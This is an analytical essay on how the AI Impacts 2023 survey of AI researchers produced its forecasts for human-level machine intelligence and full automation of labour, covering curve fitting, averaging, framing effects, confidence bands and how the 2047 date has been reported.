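Nothing in this person's answers could help an analyst choose between 2165 and 2252. SHELF's software would not fit a curve to them, because it requires each expert's lowest probability to be below 40% and the highest to be above 60%. The requirement probably exists because the program estimates the 40%, 50% and 60% points to start its search. But it also ensures that an expert's answers lie on both sides of the median, so the median never depends on extrapolation. About 85% of the fixed-years answers on FAOL would fail this requirement, as would at least half of those on HLMI.

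The families differ less in their probabilities for 2116, which range from 22% to 28%, than in their 50% dates. The aggregate averages the probabilities, which may explain why Adamczewski reports no dramatic effect of the distribution family in any variation of the analysis. The reanalysis, which uses flexible distributions and combines them differently, also gives a 50% date for FAOL very close to the published one. This is some reassurance about the calculation, but it doesn't show what the fixed-years respondents would have said about 2116, because each method has to assume something about the years after 2073.

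### The missing possibility of "never"

Every gamma curve eventually rises to 1, so no choice of *k* and *θ* can reproduce the CDF of a respondent who thinks HLMI might never arrive. The Weibull and generalised gamma distributions have the same limitation.

This affects the answers of "never" that Grace and colleagues replaced with 100 million years. Suppose someone gives 20 years for a 10% chance, 60 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve matches the first two answers but not the third, which adds a squared error of 0.01. The curve reaches 90% after about 135 years, so the fit removes most of the scepticism that the cleaning rules had kept in the data.

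For HLMI, the effect on the 50% date must be tiny, since only about four people seem to have answered "never" even to the 90% question. The effect is harder to assess for the fixed-years group, because someone who gave 10%, 20% and 25% might have expected the probability to stop at 30% or to reach 100% eventually, and the form had no place to say which.

An analyst could allow for "never" by multiplying the gamma CDF by a ceiling *c*, the probability that the event ever happens. The curve would then have three parameters for three answers. But answers that stop at 40 or 50 years contain little information about the ceiling, and many values of *c* would fit almost equally well. Asking respondents directly how likely it is that HLMI will ever be feasible would provide a value for *c*.

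## Averaging the fitted curves into one

Once the fitting is done, every respondent has a curve that gives a probability of HLMI for any future year, including years that the questionnaire never mentioned. Grace and colleagues combined the curves by taking the mean of all the probabilities at each year. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent *i*'s probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years, and *n* is the number of respondents, the combined curve is

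F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t).

AI Impacts calls this the "average curve" on its 2023 results page and called it an "equal mixture" of distributions for the 2022 survey. Statisticians call it a mixture or linear pool. *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2019) describes it as the most popular way to combine forecasts given as whole distributions.

Each of the 1,714 respondents has the same weight, regardless of how many papers they have written or how much they have thought about the question. The preprint by Grace and colleagues describes the weighting slightly differently, as combining the two framings "with equal weight". The two weightings give almost the same curve because the groups are close in size, with 875 people in one and 837 in the other.

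### A small example

Three imaginary respondents show how the averaging works. All three answered in the fixed-probabilities framing. The early respondent gave 2, 7 and 15 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, the middle one gave 5, 20 and 50 years, and the late one gave 20, 50 and 100 years. These figures are the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of the real answers. Gamma curves that closely follow them give these probabilities:

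| Respondent | By 2027 | By 2033 | By 2047 | By 2073 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 26% | 71% | 98% | 100% |
| Middle | 7% | 24% | 59% | 89% |
| Late | 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 50% |
| Average | 11% | 32% | 57% | 80% |

The bottom row is a valid CDF because the average of curves that never fall also never falls. It is not a gamma curve, though, and it doesn't match any of the three people's views.

The early respondent contributes almost four-fifths of the average probability for 2027. By 2073 that person's curve has stopped rising, and further increases in the average depend mostly on how fast the late respondent's curve rises.

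### What the average means

Suppose someone picks one of the 1,714 respondents at random and adopts that person's curve. Before they know who was picked, the probability they should give to HLMI by any year is exactly the mixture's value for that year. In the example, each respondent has a one-in-three chance of being picked, so the probability for 2047 is the average of 98%, 59% and 14%.

The averaged curve is a reasonable choice for someone who has no idea which researchers to trust. It doesn't predict what the group would agree on after a discussion or describe a typical respondent.

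Averaging also combines each researcher's own uncertainty with the disagreement between researchers, and the final number doesn't show how much of each there is. An average of 10% for a given year could mean that everyone gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by then, or that one person in ten is certain it will and the other nine are certain it won't.

For a predicted wait, one can write the two parts as a sum. If respondent *i*'s curve has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ is the average of the means, then the variance of the mixture is

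(1/n) Σ σᵢ² + (1/n) Σ (μᵢ − μ)².

*Variance*, a measure of spread, is the square of the standard deviation. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) labels the first term average individual uncertainty and the second disagreement. If one person expects a wait of 10 years and another a wait of 40, each with a standard deviation of 5 years, the mixture has a standard deviation of almost 16 years, mostly because of the 30-year gap between the two expected waits.

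The formula is awkward to use on the HLMI answers because a few enormous waits would dominate both terms. A version for probabilities avoids this. At any year,

F(1 − F) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(1 − Fᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − F)².

The left side is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability *F*. The first term on the right is again the average individual uncertainty, and the second is disagreement. The left side is 0.09 for both of the 10% groups above. That variance is all individual uncertainty in the group where everyone says 10%, and all disagreement in the group where one person in ten is certain.

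The survey falls between these cases. The published percentiles for the fixed-years group allow a rough estimate. If the answers were spread evenly between those percentiles, disagreement would account for almost 40% of the total variance at 20 years and a little over 40% at 40 years. So a good part of the aggregate forecast's width comes from disagreement between researchers, and the rest comes from each researcher's own uncertainty.

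Some of the disagreement is regional. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues computed separate mixtures by the region where respondents had studied as undergraduates. The mixture reached 50% at 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and at 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The mixture for the whole sample reached 50% at 45 years, well away from both groups' dates.

Researchers in other fields deal with this in different ways. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, which uses the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, calculates its measures of uncertainty for each forecaster before averaging, so that disagreement between forecasters doesn't affect them. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for turning expert judgments into probability distributions, recommends a measure of how much two experts' distributions overlap, from 0 for no overlap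 to 1 for identical distributions. It says that when the overlap is low, pooling may hide a real disagreement that the analyst should report separately. The measure is about 0.32 for the early and late respondents in the example.

The mixture is also open to theoretical objections. For example, *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that averaging well-calibrated experts' forecasts produces too wide a range.

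### Checking the average by hand

The average curve for the whole sample equals the average of its subgroups' average curves, weighted by subgroup size, so readers can check the published result one framing at a time. The fixed-years group is easier to check because everyone in it gave probabilities for the same three dates, and those can be averaged without fitting curves.

A straight line between this group's raw averages, 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40, reaches 50% at

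20 + 20 × (50 − 34.7) / (54.6 − 34.7) ≈ 35.4 years.

The straight-line estimate is about a year later than the 34 years from the fitted gamma curves, probably because a straight line is too simple. The group's average rose by 1.6 percentage points a year between the 10-year and 20-year questions and by 1.0 point a year after that, which suggests a curve that flattens as it rises and runs slightly above the line. A parabola through all three averages reaches 50% at 33.5 years.

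School algebra on three numbers thus gives a result within a year of the one obtained by fitting 837 curves. The main figure in the 2016 paper by Grace and colleagues included something similar, a smoothed line through all the raw data points, made without fitting individual curves.

The same parabola gives this group an average of about 40% in 2047. The full sample reaches 50% that year and the two groups are nearly equal in size, so the fixed-probabilities group must average about 60%.

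### Why the curve reaches 10% so early

The published curve reaches these levels, with the 20% and 80% dates coming from Adamczewski's reanalysis:

| Probability of HLMI | Year | Years after the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 4 |
| 20% | 2031 | 8 |
| 50% | 2047 | 24 |
| 80% | 2110 | 87 |

The answers suggest that no more than half of the researchers would have given a 10% chance by 2027. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median answer for a 10% chance was 5 years, so at least half the group put that date at 2028 or later. In the fixed-years group, at least half gave a chance of 10% or less by 2033, and their figure for 2027 can't have been higher.

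Taken at face value, the survey's figures mean that at least half of respondents gave HLMI no more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and many of them must have gone far below that. If this half averaged 5%, the other half would have to average 15% for the overall average to reach 10%, and a lower average in the first half would require a higher one in the second.

For 2033, the median answer in the fixed-years group was 10%, but the mean was 18.3% because a minority gave much higher answers. At least 15% of the group gave a chance of 50% or more, and they account for at least 7.5 of the 18.3 percentage points, while the half with the lowest answers accounts for at most 5.

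Sceptics can do little to offset this, because a probability can't go below zero. If a respondent who gave a 1% chance by 2027 had given one in a million instead, the average would have fallen by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. An answer of 60% from the same person would have raised it by more than 0.03 points. At the early end of the curve, where most probabilities are already close to zero, the average is therefore sensitive to the optimists' answers but barely affected by how sceptical the sceptics are.

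One could defend this, because if a tenth of the researchers in a field are sure something is about to happen, an outsider who can't judge between them and their colleagues has reason to take the possibility seriously. But the 10% date then describes the size and confidence of a minority more than the opinion of the field.

### Why it takes so long to reach 80%

The opposite happens at the late end. The averaged curve takes 16 years to climb from 20% to 50% and another 63 years to reach 80%. A single gamma curve through the same 20% and 50% dates would reach 80% in the late 2070s, about three decades earlier.

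By 2047, the curves of respondents who expect HLMI soon are already near 100%, so any further rise in the average depends mostly on those who expect it late. In the fixed-years group, at least 15% of respondents gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less by 2063. Even if everyone else in that group had been certain of HLMI by then, the group's average could not have exceeded 86.5%.

The random draw also shows why the averaged curve flattens, even if no individual respondent expects progress to slow down. Suppose someone picked one of the three imaginary respondents at random in 2023 without looking at the name, and HLMI has still not arrived by 2033. The early respondent had given this only a 29% chance, and the late one 98%. The probability that the early respondent was picked therefore drops from 33% to about 14%, while the probability for the late respondent rises to almost half. As the years pass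 without HLMI, a person who uses the mixture relies more on the respondents who expected a long wait.

The 2110 date is less secure than the others because it depends on the fitted curves decades after the last horizon on the fixed-years form. The broad pattern of a fast start and a slow finish depends less on the curves, because it already appears in the raw averages.

### The band around the curve

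The published chart has a shaded band along the aggregate forecast, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. In the 2016 paper, Grace and colleagues explained that they made such a band by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample by drawing new samples from the one already collected.

Applied to the 2023 data, the method starts by drawing 1,714 respondents at random from the 1,714 in the sample, returning each one to the pool before the next draw. Some people appear two or three times, and about 37% don't appear at all. Averaging the curves of the people drawn gives a slightly different aggregate, and the process is repeated many times. For each year, the band covers the middle 95% of the resulting averages. The 2016 analysis repeated the process 10,000 times. It also "clustered" the draws on respondents, meaning that all of a person's answers stayed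 together. Treating three answers from one person as independent evidence would have made the band too narrow.

The band should extend roughly one or two years on either side of 2047. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of their number. If respondents' probabilities for 2047 have a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, which is consistent with the published percentiles, the standard error is 35 / √1714, or 0.85 points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the average would be 50% plus or minus 1.7 points. The curve rises by a little over one point a year around 2047, so 1.7 points corresponds to one or two years.

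Individual opinions vary far more than the published bootstrap band does. The middle 70% of the fixed-years answers for 2043 range from 4% to 75%. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot, and suspects that some casual readers have mistaken the published band for the range of expert opinion. AI Impacts' reanalysis omits the bootstrap band and shades the middle half of the individual curves instead.

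The difference also matters when comparing surveys. Grace and colleagues warn in the caption that the 2023 band is thinner than the 2022 band only because the sample was larger, so the thinner band isn't evidence of growing agreement. With 461 answers in 2022 and the same spread of opinion, the calculation above gives a margin of 3.2 points, nearly twice the 2023 figure. A survey of 171,400 researchers who disagreed just as much would have a margin of less than 0.2 points.

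The band covers only random sampling error. Every resample uses the same questions, fitted curves and 1,714 people, so the band can't account for how different wording would change the date or how the 85% of invited researchers who did not respond would have answered.

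## Deciding which answers to pool

The mixture gives every curve the same weight, so its 50% date depends on which curves go into it. Grace and colleagues pooled the answers from both framings, although one framing produces much later dates than the other. If they had kept the framings apart, the HLMI date would have been 2040 or 2057, depending on the framing. They did not pool the HLMI answers with the FAOL answers, although the two questions seem to describe almost the same achievement. Tom Adamczewski merged the two sets of answers and got 2073.

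### One event, two framings

The average of the 875 fixed-probabilities curves reaches 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the average of the 837 fixed-years curves reaches it after 34 years, in 2057. The average of all the curves reaches 50% after 24 years, which gives the published forecast of 2047.

The typed answers already contain this gap, so the curve fitting didn't create it. In the median answers, the fixed-years group's wait is 10 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 40 years for a 50% chance, twice the other group's 5 and 20 years.

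Chance can't explain the difference either. The two groups' average probabilities for 2047 are about 20 percentage points apart. Random assignment would typically produce a difference of one or two points, given the size of the groups and how much the answers varied.

The same thing happens with other milestones, and happened in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. One 2023 question was about when machines could do a retail salesperson's job. In AI Impacts' reanalysis, Adamczewski points out that the median fixed-years respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2043, while about 85% of respondents in the other group thought it would reach a 50% chance by then or sooner.

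Grace and colleagues report the pattern without explaining it. One possible cause is the choice of horizons in the fixed-years framing. A person with no firm opinion who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that 10 years is early and answer accordingly. Respondents may also misread the three blanks as separate periods, a mistake that delays the forecast and is possible only in this framing.

### Why the combined date is 24 years

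The midpoint between 17 and 34 years is 25.5, which would put the 50% date in 2048 or 2049. The combined forecast comes out earlier because it averages the two groups' probabilities at each year and never averages their dates. If F_P is the average curve of the fixed-probabilities group and F_Y that of the fixed-years group, the pooled curve is

F(t) = [875 F_P(t) + 837 F_Y(t)] / 1,712.

The groups are almost equal in size, so the pooled curve reaches 50% when one group is about as far above 50% as the other is below it. This happens at 24 years, when the groups are near 60% and 40%. The fixed-probabilities curve took 7 years to rise from 50% to 60%, while the fixed-years curve takes another 10 years to rise from 40% to 50%, so the pooled date is closer to that of the steeper fixed-probabilities curve.

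The difference from the midpoint is small here but can be much larger. Suppose one person is certain that HLMI will arrive in exactly 17 years, and another gives it a 30% chance by then and a 50% chance by year 34. Their average is about 15% just before year 17 and about 65% just after, so the pooled 50% date is year 17. It would stay there if the second person moved their 50% date to year 60 but still gave a 30% chance by year 17.

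### The reason for using both framings

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues say they pooled the answers because they lacked evidence about which framing is more accurate. The journal version omits this reason. It is a fair reason to use both framings, but weighting them equally is still a choice, and it affects the date. If the fixed-probabilities group had three-quarters of the weight, the 50% date would be about 2043. With a quarter, it would be about 2051. These estimates assume that each group's curve is roughly straight between 17 and 34 years.

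The 17-year gap between the framings is also larger than the 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The gap does not explain the drop, because both surveys used both framings. Grace and colleagues add that even the later framing's forecast of 34 years is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

### Every task and every occupation

The FAOL forecast comes from 774 answers and reaches 50% in 2116, which is 69 years after the HLMI date. The gap is older than the 2023 survey:

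| Survey | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap | FAOL answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 97 (before cleaning) |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 202 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 774 |

(The journal paper gives the 2016 date for FAOL as 2138 in a table and 2136 in the text.)

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising because an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. But respondents gave FAOL lower chances. In the fixed-years framing, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL.

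No individual contradicted themselves, since each respondent got only one of the two questions. The inconsistency is between randomly chosen groups. Dividing the sample by both question and framing gives four groups, and the typed answers show how long the median respondent in each expected to wait for a 10% chance:

| | Fixed-probabilities framing | Fixed-years framing |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 years | 10 years |
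| FAOL | 40 years | 50 years |

Changing the framing adds 5 or 10 years, while changing the event from tasks to occupations adds 35 or 40.

### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they list some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruptions to science, so FAOL respondents could include such disruptions in their forecasts.

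This can't be the main explanation unless the researchers were extremely pessimistic. Suppose the two events are the same and only the instruction separates the answers. The chance of FAOL within 20 years must then be at least the chance of no disruption multiplied by the chance of HLMI without disruption. The average answers were 12.3% for FAOL and 34.7% for HLMI, so the chance of no disruption could be at most about 35%. Researchers would have to expect, on average, roughly a two-in-three chance that something would derail AI research by 2043.

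Question order is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for it. FAOL is reached only when the last occupation becomes automatable, so these respondents had just thought about one of the hardest cases. HLMI respondents considered "every task" without having to name one.

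Other results also suggest that concrete examples lead to later dates. The combined forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years, which is three years longer than the forecast for all tasks together even though it is a single task. The forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers are later still. Between 2022 and 2023, the average 50% date moved earlier by about 32 years for the last occupation and about 38 years for FAOL, compared with 12.5 years for HLMI. (These averages exclude the most extreme answers and cover only the fixed-probabilities framing.) One would expect this pattern if people based their FAOL answer on the job they had just named, although the margins of error on the first two figures are more than 20 years either way.

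The preprint by Grace and colleagues mentions two further possibilities, both missing from the journal version. One is that respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. The jobs they named as the last to be automated offer little support for this. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which involves physical work, came third with 56, and no manual trade was among the top five categories.

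The other possibility is that respondents took FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers. Both questions ruled out that reading, but "full automation of labor" sounds as if it describes an economy more than a technology. The survey has no question that could test whether respondents read it this way.

### The case for one headline

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of the same question and argues for combining them into one estimate. On this view, most readers will remember a single number, and publishing two lets them choose the one that suits what they already believe.

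Adamczewski checked which of the two dates people report by looking at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Eleven gave no figures from the survey, and two gave only results other than these dates. Of the remaining seven, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

Seven articles are a small sample, and Adamczewski describes the count as a brief investigation. Still, if authors who cite only one date were equally likely to pick either, the chance of all six picking HLMI would be 1 in 64. The count doesn't show why they picked it. Some may have preferred the earlier date, but others may have wanted the question with more than twice as many answers, or the one closer to their own subject. The preprint's abstract gives both dates, so anyone who read it had seen the other figure.

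Adamczewski also argues that anyone who refuses to merge HLMI and FAOL because the wording changes the answers should, for consistency, refuse to merge fixed years and fixed probabilities, where the wording also changes the answers. Grace and colleagues merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers but kept HLMI and FAOL separate.

Merging requires a decision about weights, because there are 1,714 HLMI answers and 774 FAOL answers. If every answer counted once, HLMI would make up 69% of the total. The group sizes reflect how the survey team divided up the questionnaire, and Adamczewski wanted the two questions to count equally. The reanalysis therefore resamples the FAOL answers until there are as many of them as HLMI answers, so each FAOL answer appears about 2.2 times on average. This changes the weights but adds no information about what researchers think.

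### The case for two dates

Grace and colleagues don't directly explain why they report the dates separately. They come closest in the journal version, where they suggest that participants may "think of these as less closely connected" than the definitions imply. If so, the two groups were forecasting different events, and averaging their answers doesn't produce a forecast of either one.

This also weakens the argument from consistency. The two framings use the same definition of HLMI, so pooling them assumes only that respondents have at least a vague curve in mind. Pooling HLMI with FAOL also assumes that they took two different definitions to describe the same event, and the 69-year gap is evidence that they didn't.

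A merged date hides that gap, since it would look the same if both groups had agreed on it. It also hides changes over time. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date hardly moved while the FAOL date shifted later by 26 years, although the early FAOL samples are small. Showing the range of individual answers alongside the merged curve, as the reanalysis does, only partly solves the problem, because readers will take the range as disagreement among experts when some of it comes from asking them different questions. Adamczewski acknowledges this in a footnote, says that the separate results should remain available, and has only "moderate" confidence that merging is an improvement.

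Some evidence favors using the HLMI date rather than averaging it with the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues treat this as a very rough check, since it isn't clear how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

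Readers learn more about what the researchers said from two dates than from one. Adamczewski is probably right that most people will repeat only the first, but a writer can deal with that by putting both in the same sentence.

### The merged estimate

The reanalysis gives these dates:

| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
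| HLMI and FAOL merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows are Adamczewski's reruns of the original calculation. The HLMI rerun reproduces the published 2047, but the FAOL rerun gives 2110 instead of 2116.

For the merged row, Adamczewski changed the set of answers, pooled them using the median instead of the mean, and replaced the gamma distributions with flexible ones. Using flexible distributions makes little difference, but the move from 2047 to 2073 still doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

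The first two rows allow a rough estimate of that. In 2073, the original HLMI curve is at about two-thirds and the FAOL curve is at about one-third. Averaging them with equal weight, while keeping the original method, would give a 50% date in the early 2070s. That is close to 2073, so adding the FAOL answers seems to account for nearly all of the change in the middle date.

The change of rule affects the 20% and 80% dates much more. In 2110, the original curves stand at 80% and 50%, so their equal-weight average is only 65% and would not reach 80% until much later. Adamczewski's merged curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either original curve. The equal-weight average would reach 20% in the mid-2030s, more than a decade before the merged curve.

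## Reading dates off the curve and reporting them

The aggregate curve F(t) gives a probability for any number of years *t* after the survey. To get a date, an analyst finds the *t* at which F(t) = 0.5 and adds it to 2023. No simple formula gives this *t*, because F is an average of 1,714 different gamma curves, but a computer can evaluate F at closely spaced times and find where it crosses 50%. For HLMI, F crosses 50% at 24 years, which gives 2047.

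Dates can be read more precisely where the curve is steeper. A small error ΔF in the probability moves the date by about ΔF / F′(t) years, where F′(t) is the slope. The published curve rises from 10% to 20% between 2027 and 2031, so an error of one percentage point there moves the date by less than half a year. Around 2047 the same error moves it by a little under a year. From 2047 to 2110 the curve rises 30 points in 63 years, so a one-point error moves the date by about two years on average, and by more towards the end.

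### Rounding

In its first report on the 2022 survey, AI Impacts put the wait for a 50% chance at 36.6 years, rounded this to 37 and added it to 2022 to get 2059. Later publications give 2060, and the survey team attributes the change to code edits and better data cleaning.

Rounding may also have contributed. In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues give the 2022 date as 2060 but the 2022 wait as 37 years, which would make the date 2059. Both figures could be right if they counted from the middle of 2022, when the survey took place. For example, a wait of 37.3 years from July 2022 would end in late 2059, which rounds to 2060. They don't say how they counted, so this is a guess.

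The 2023 survey took place in October, so 24 years later is October 2047. If 24 is a rounded figure, the crossing could fall anywhere from spring 2047 to spring 2048. This hardly matters for the forecast, since the sampling error alone is a year or two, but it matters slightly more when comparing two forecasts. If the earlier forecast is dated 2059 rather than 2060, the well-known 13-year drop becomes a 12-year drop.

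### Three readings of 2047

People often treat these statements as interchangeable:

- The researchers' average probability of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047.
- The middle researcher's 50% date is 2047.
- Half of researchers expect HLMI by 2047.

Grace and colleagues computed only the average, and an average of 50% is compatible with almost any share of researchers being above or below 50%. Suppose four out of ten researchers are certain of HLMI by 2047 and the other six each give it a one-in-six chance. The average is 50%, but only four expect HLMI by then. If six of them say 75% and four say 12.5%, the average is again 50%, but six expect it.

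In the fixed-probabilities group, the median typed answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, or 2043. In the fixed-years group, the median typed chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, which puts that group's middle date at about 2063. The middle researcher's date across both groups must lie between these two. In the reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski notes that using medians gives a 50% year very similar to the published one. Someone who mistakes the average forecast for the middle researcher's forecast therefore gets roughly the right year for HLMI, but only because of how these answers are spread.

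Another problem with the statement about half of researchers is that "expect" is ambiguous. If it means "consider more likely than not", the statement is equivalent to the one about the middle researcher. Many readers will take the statement to mean that half the field is fairly confident, but the median date for a 90% chance in the fixed-probabilities group was 2073, 50 years away.

### How others have reported the date

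*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, describes the method briefly and accurately. It says that the analysts fitted a gamma CDF to each response and found the mean curve, and that the resulting forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. It attributes the date to the forecast rather than to any researcher.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says instead that the survey found "a median estimate of a 50 percent probability of HLMI by 2047". Most readers would take this to mean that the analysts lined up the researchers' estimates and picked the middle one. The wording is an easy mistake to make because 2047 is a median, but it is the median of the averaged curve.

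*Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, from the news site VentureBeat, makes a more consequential error. It says participants "reported" that the chance of machines outperforming humans in every task could reach 10% in just three years. That 10% is an average of participants' answers, and it came that early only because a minority gave much higher probabilities. The article does keep the condition that science continues undisrupted.

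The survey's journal paper is also sometimes imprecise about the HLMI date. One passage calls it the "mean 50% prediction". Taken literally, that would be the average of people's 50% dates, which in the fixed-probabilities group is more than 1,300 years away. Elsewhere the paper calls it the "median year", which is correct for the averaged curve but can lead to the same misreading as the 2026 review.

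### The drop from 2060 to 2047

The 13-year drop is the difference between the dates read off two mixtures, one for each survey. To test whether the answers themselves had changed, the authors also used the fixed-probabilities group, in which everyone typed the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI.

To keep a few enormous answers from dominating the means, Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which discards a fixed share of the lowest and highest answers in each sample and compares the means of the rest. The test statistic is

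T = (m₁ − m₂) / √(d₁ + d₂), where d = (n − 1)s² / [h(h − 1)] for each sample.

Here *m* is the trimmed mean, *n* the number of answers and *h* the number left after trimming. The variance *s*² is calculated after replacing each discarded answer with the nearest remaining one. The authors used a bootstrap version of the test, which resamples the data repeatedly to judge how large T must be to rule out chance.

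The trimmed mean fell by 12.5 years between the surveys, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. The test statistic T was 4.96, with a reported p-value of .0001, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if researchers' views had stayed the same.

The test uses no gamma curves, extrapolation or averaging of probabilities, so even large errors in the analysis's curves wouldn't change its result. The two surveys replaced "never" with different values, but this doesn't affect the test either, as long as such answers are rare enough for trimming to discard them.

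The 12.5 years needs one adjustment before it can be compared with the 13. The test compares waits, and a researcher whose date for HLMI never changed would still have reported a shorter wait in 2023 because time had passed. Grace and colleagues put the gap between the surveys at fourteen months, and subtracting it leaves a shift of about 11 calendar years, with an interval from roughly 6 to 16. The same issue affects comparisons over longer periods. AI Impacts first described the 2022 forecast as about eight years shorter than the 2016 one, but six of those years were elapsed time, and the date had moved by only two years, from 2061 to 2059.

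The test covers only one framing, so it doesn't directly confirm the 13-year figure, which comes from both framings. But it makes the drop very hard to attribute to the method.

### Did the people change?

Grace and colleagues found almost no difference in HLMI dates between authors from the two original venues and those from the four added in 2023. For FAOL the difference was 6.3 years, which is small compared with the 48-year drop in that forecast.

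This check addresses the choice of venues but not turnover in the field. Each survey invited people who had published the year before, so the 2023 sample included newcomers who could not have qualified for the 2022 one. If newcomers expected HLMI sooner than the people they replaced, the forecast could have moved without anyone changing their mind. Asking the same people twice would separate the two effects. AI Impacts tried this in 2022 by contacting people who had completed its 2016 survey or a similar one from 2019, but the comparison between 2022 and 2023 doesn't use such a panel.

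Turnover in little more than a year seems unlikely to account for a shift this large. A change in opinion is more plausible, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues mention the launch as part of an "eventful year", though we can't tell from the survey which events changed people's forecasts.

The change was also uneven. The 10% date for HLMI moved two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027, but was still later than the 2025 given in the 2016 survey. For the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both questionnaires, such as folding laundry, the 50% dates moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Someone who hears only about the 13-year shift could easily think that researchers now expected everything a decade sooner.

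### One date or several

Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the curve, to show that the forecast is a spread of probabilities, and the range covered by the middle half of respondents, to show how much they disagree. Adamczewski also recommends against reducing the forecast to a single year "if at all possible", and has "very high" confidence that showing the range is an improvement, but "very low" confidence in the switch from the mean to the median.

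The suggested wording uses the merged estimate for tasks and occupations, which is a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It also gives the range for the middle half of experts, which was 1% to 60% for 2048. For 2103, that range was 25% to 100%. The wording attributes both estimates to "the median expert", which Adamczewski acknowledges is a simplification because no expert answered a question about either year.

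The year 2047 alone doesn't show how likely HLMI is to arrive much sooner. The averaged curve reaches 20% in 2031, eight years after the survey, but the 2047 date would be the same if the chance by 2031 were 2%. This difference can change what readers conclude about slowing AI down. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi discusses why researchers showed little enthusiasm for a slowdown, and reasons that one from 2024 to 2029 doesn't sound attractive if HLMI is "only scheduled for 2047". But thezvi also suggests that people who think HLMI could plausibly arrive within ten years or so should want to slow down. Many people would call a 20% chance within eight years plausible, and for them the same forecast supports slowing down.

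Reporting two dates is not automatically better than reporting one, though, because leaving out the percentages loses more information than leaving out a date. For readers who want a very short summary, Adamczewski suggests saying that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That range contains 60% of the probability. A reader could reasonably conclude that full automation won't become feasible before 2048, but the forecast gives a one-in-five chance that it will.

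The 50% date also has some advantages. It allows comparison with earlier surveys, and the answers support it better than they support the 80% date, which depends heavily on extrapolation. Pairing 2047 with an earlier point avoids that weakness:

The average of AI researchers' answers in October 2023 was a 20% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming no major disruption to science. The researchers disagreed widely.

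This is about as long as most newspaper sentences and leaves out only how much the researchers disagreed. A writer with more space could add that the middle 70% of one group's estimates of the chance of HLMI by 2043 ranged from 4% to 75%.

However the forecasts are reported, the exact years deserve less weight than their precision suggests. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates, and that studying the issues they raise more closely is often better than acting on the exact numbers.

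### An opinion from October 2023

The 2047 forecast is based on what researchers thought in October 2023, so it doesn't account for later progress in AI. Such forecasts can change quickly, as this one did when it dropped by 13 years in little more than a year.

Another of the survey's forecasts already looks too late. The combined 50% date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 2050, 27 years after the survey. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Early success doesn't refute a probability forecast, because the curve allowed some chance of it. But anyone forecasting HLMI now can take into account these results, which weren't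 available to the 2023 respondents.

According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers took part when AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024. The results were public by October 2026. The forecast for the mathematics question was about 2054, so another year of progress had not made researchers more optimistic on this question.

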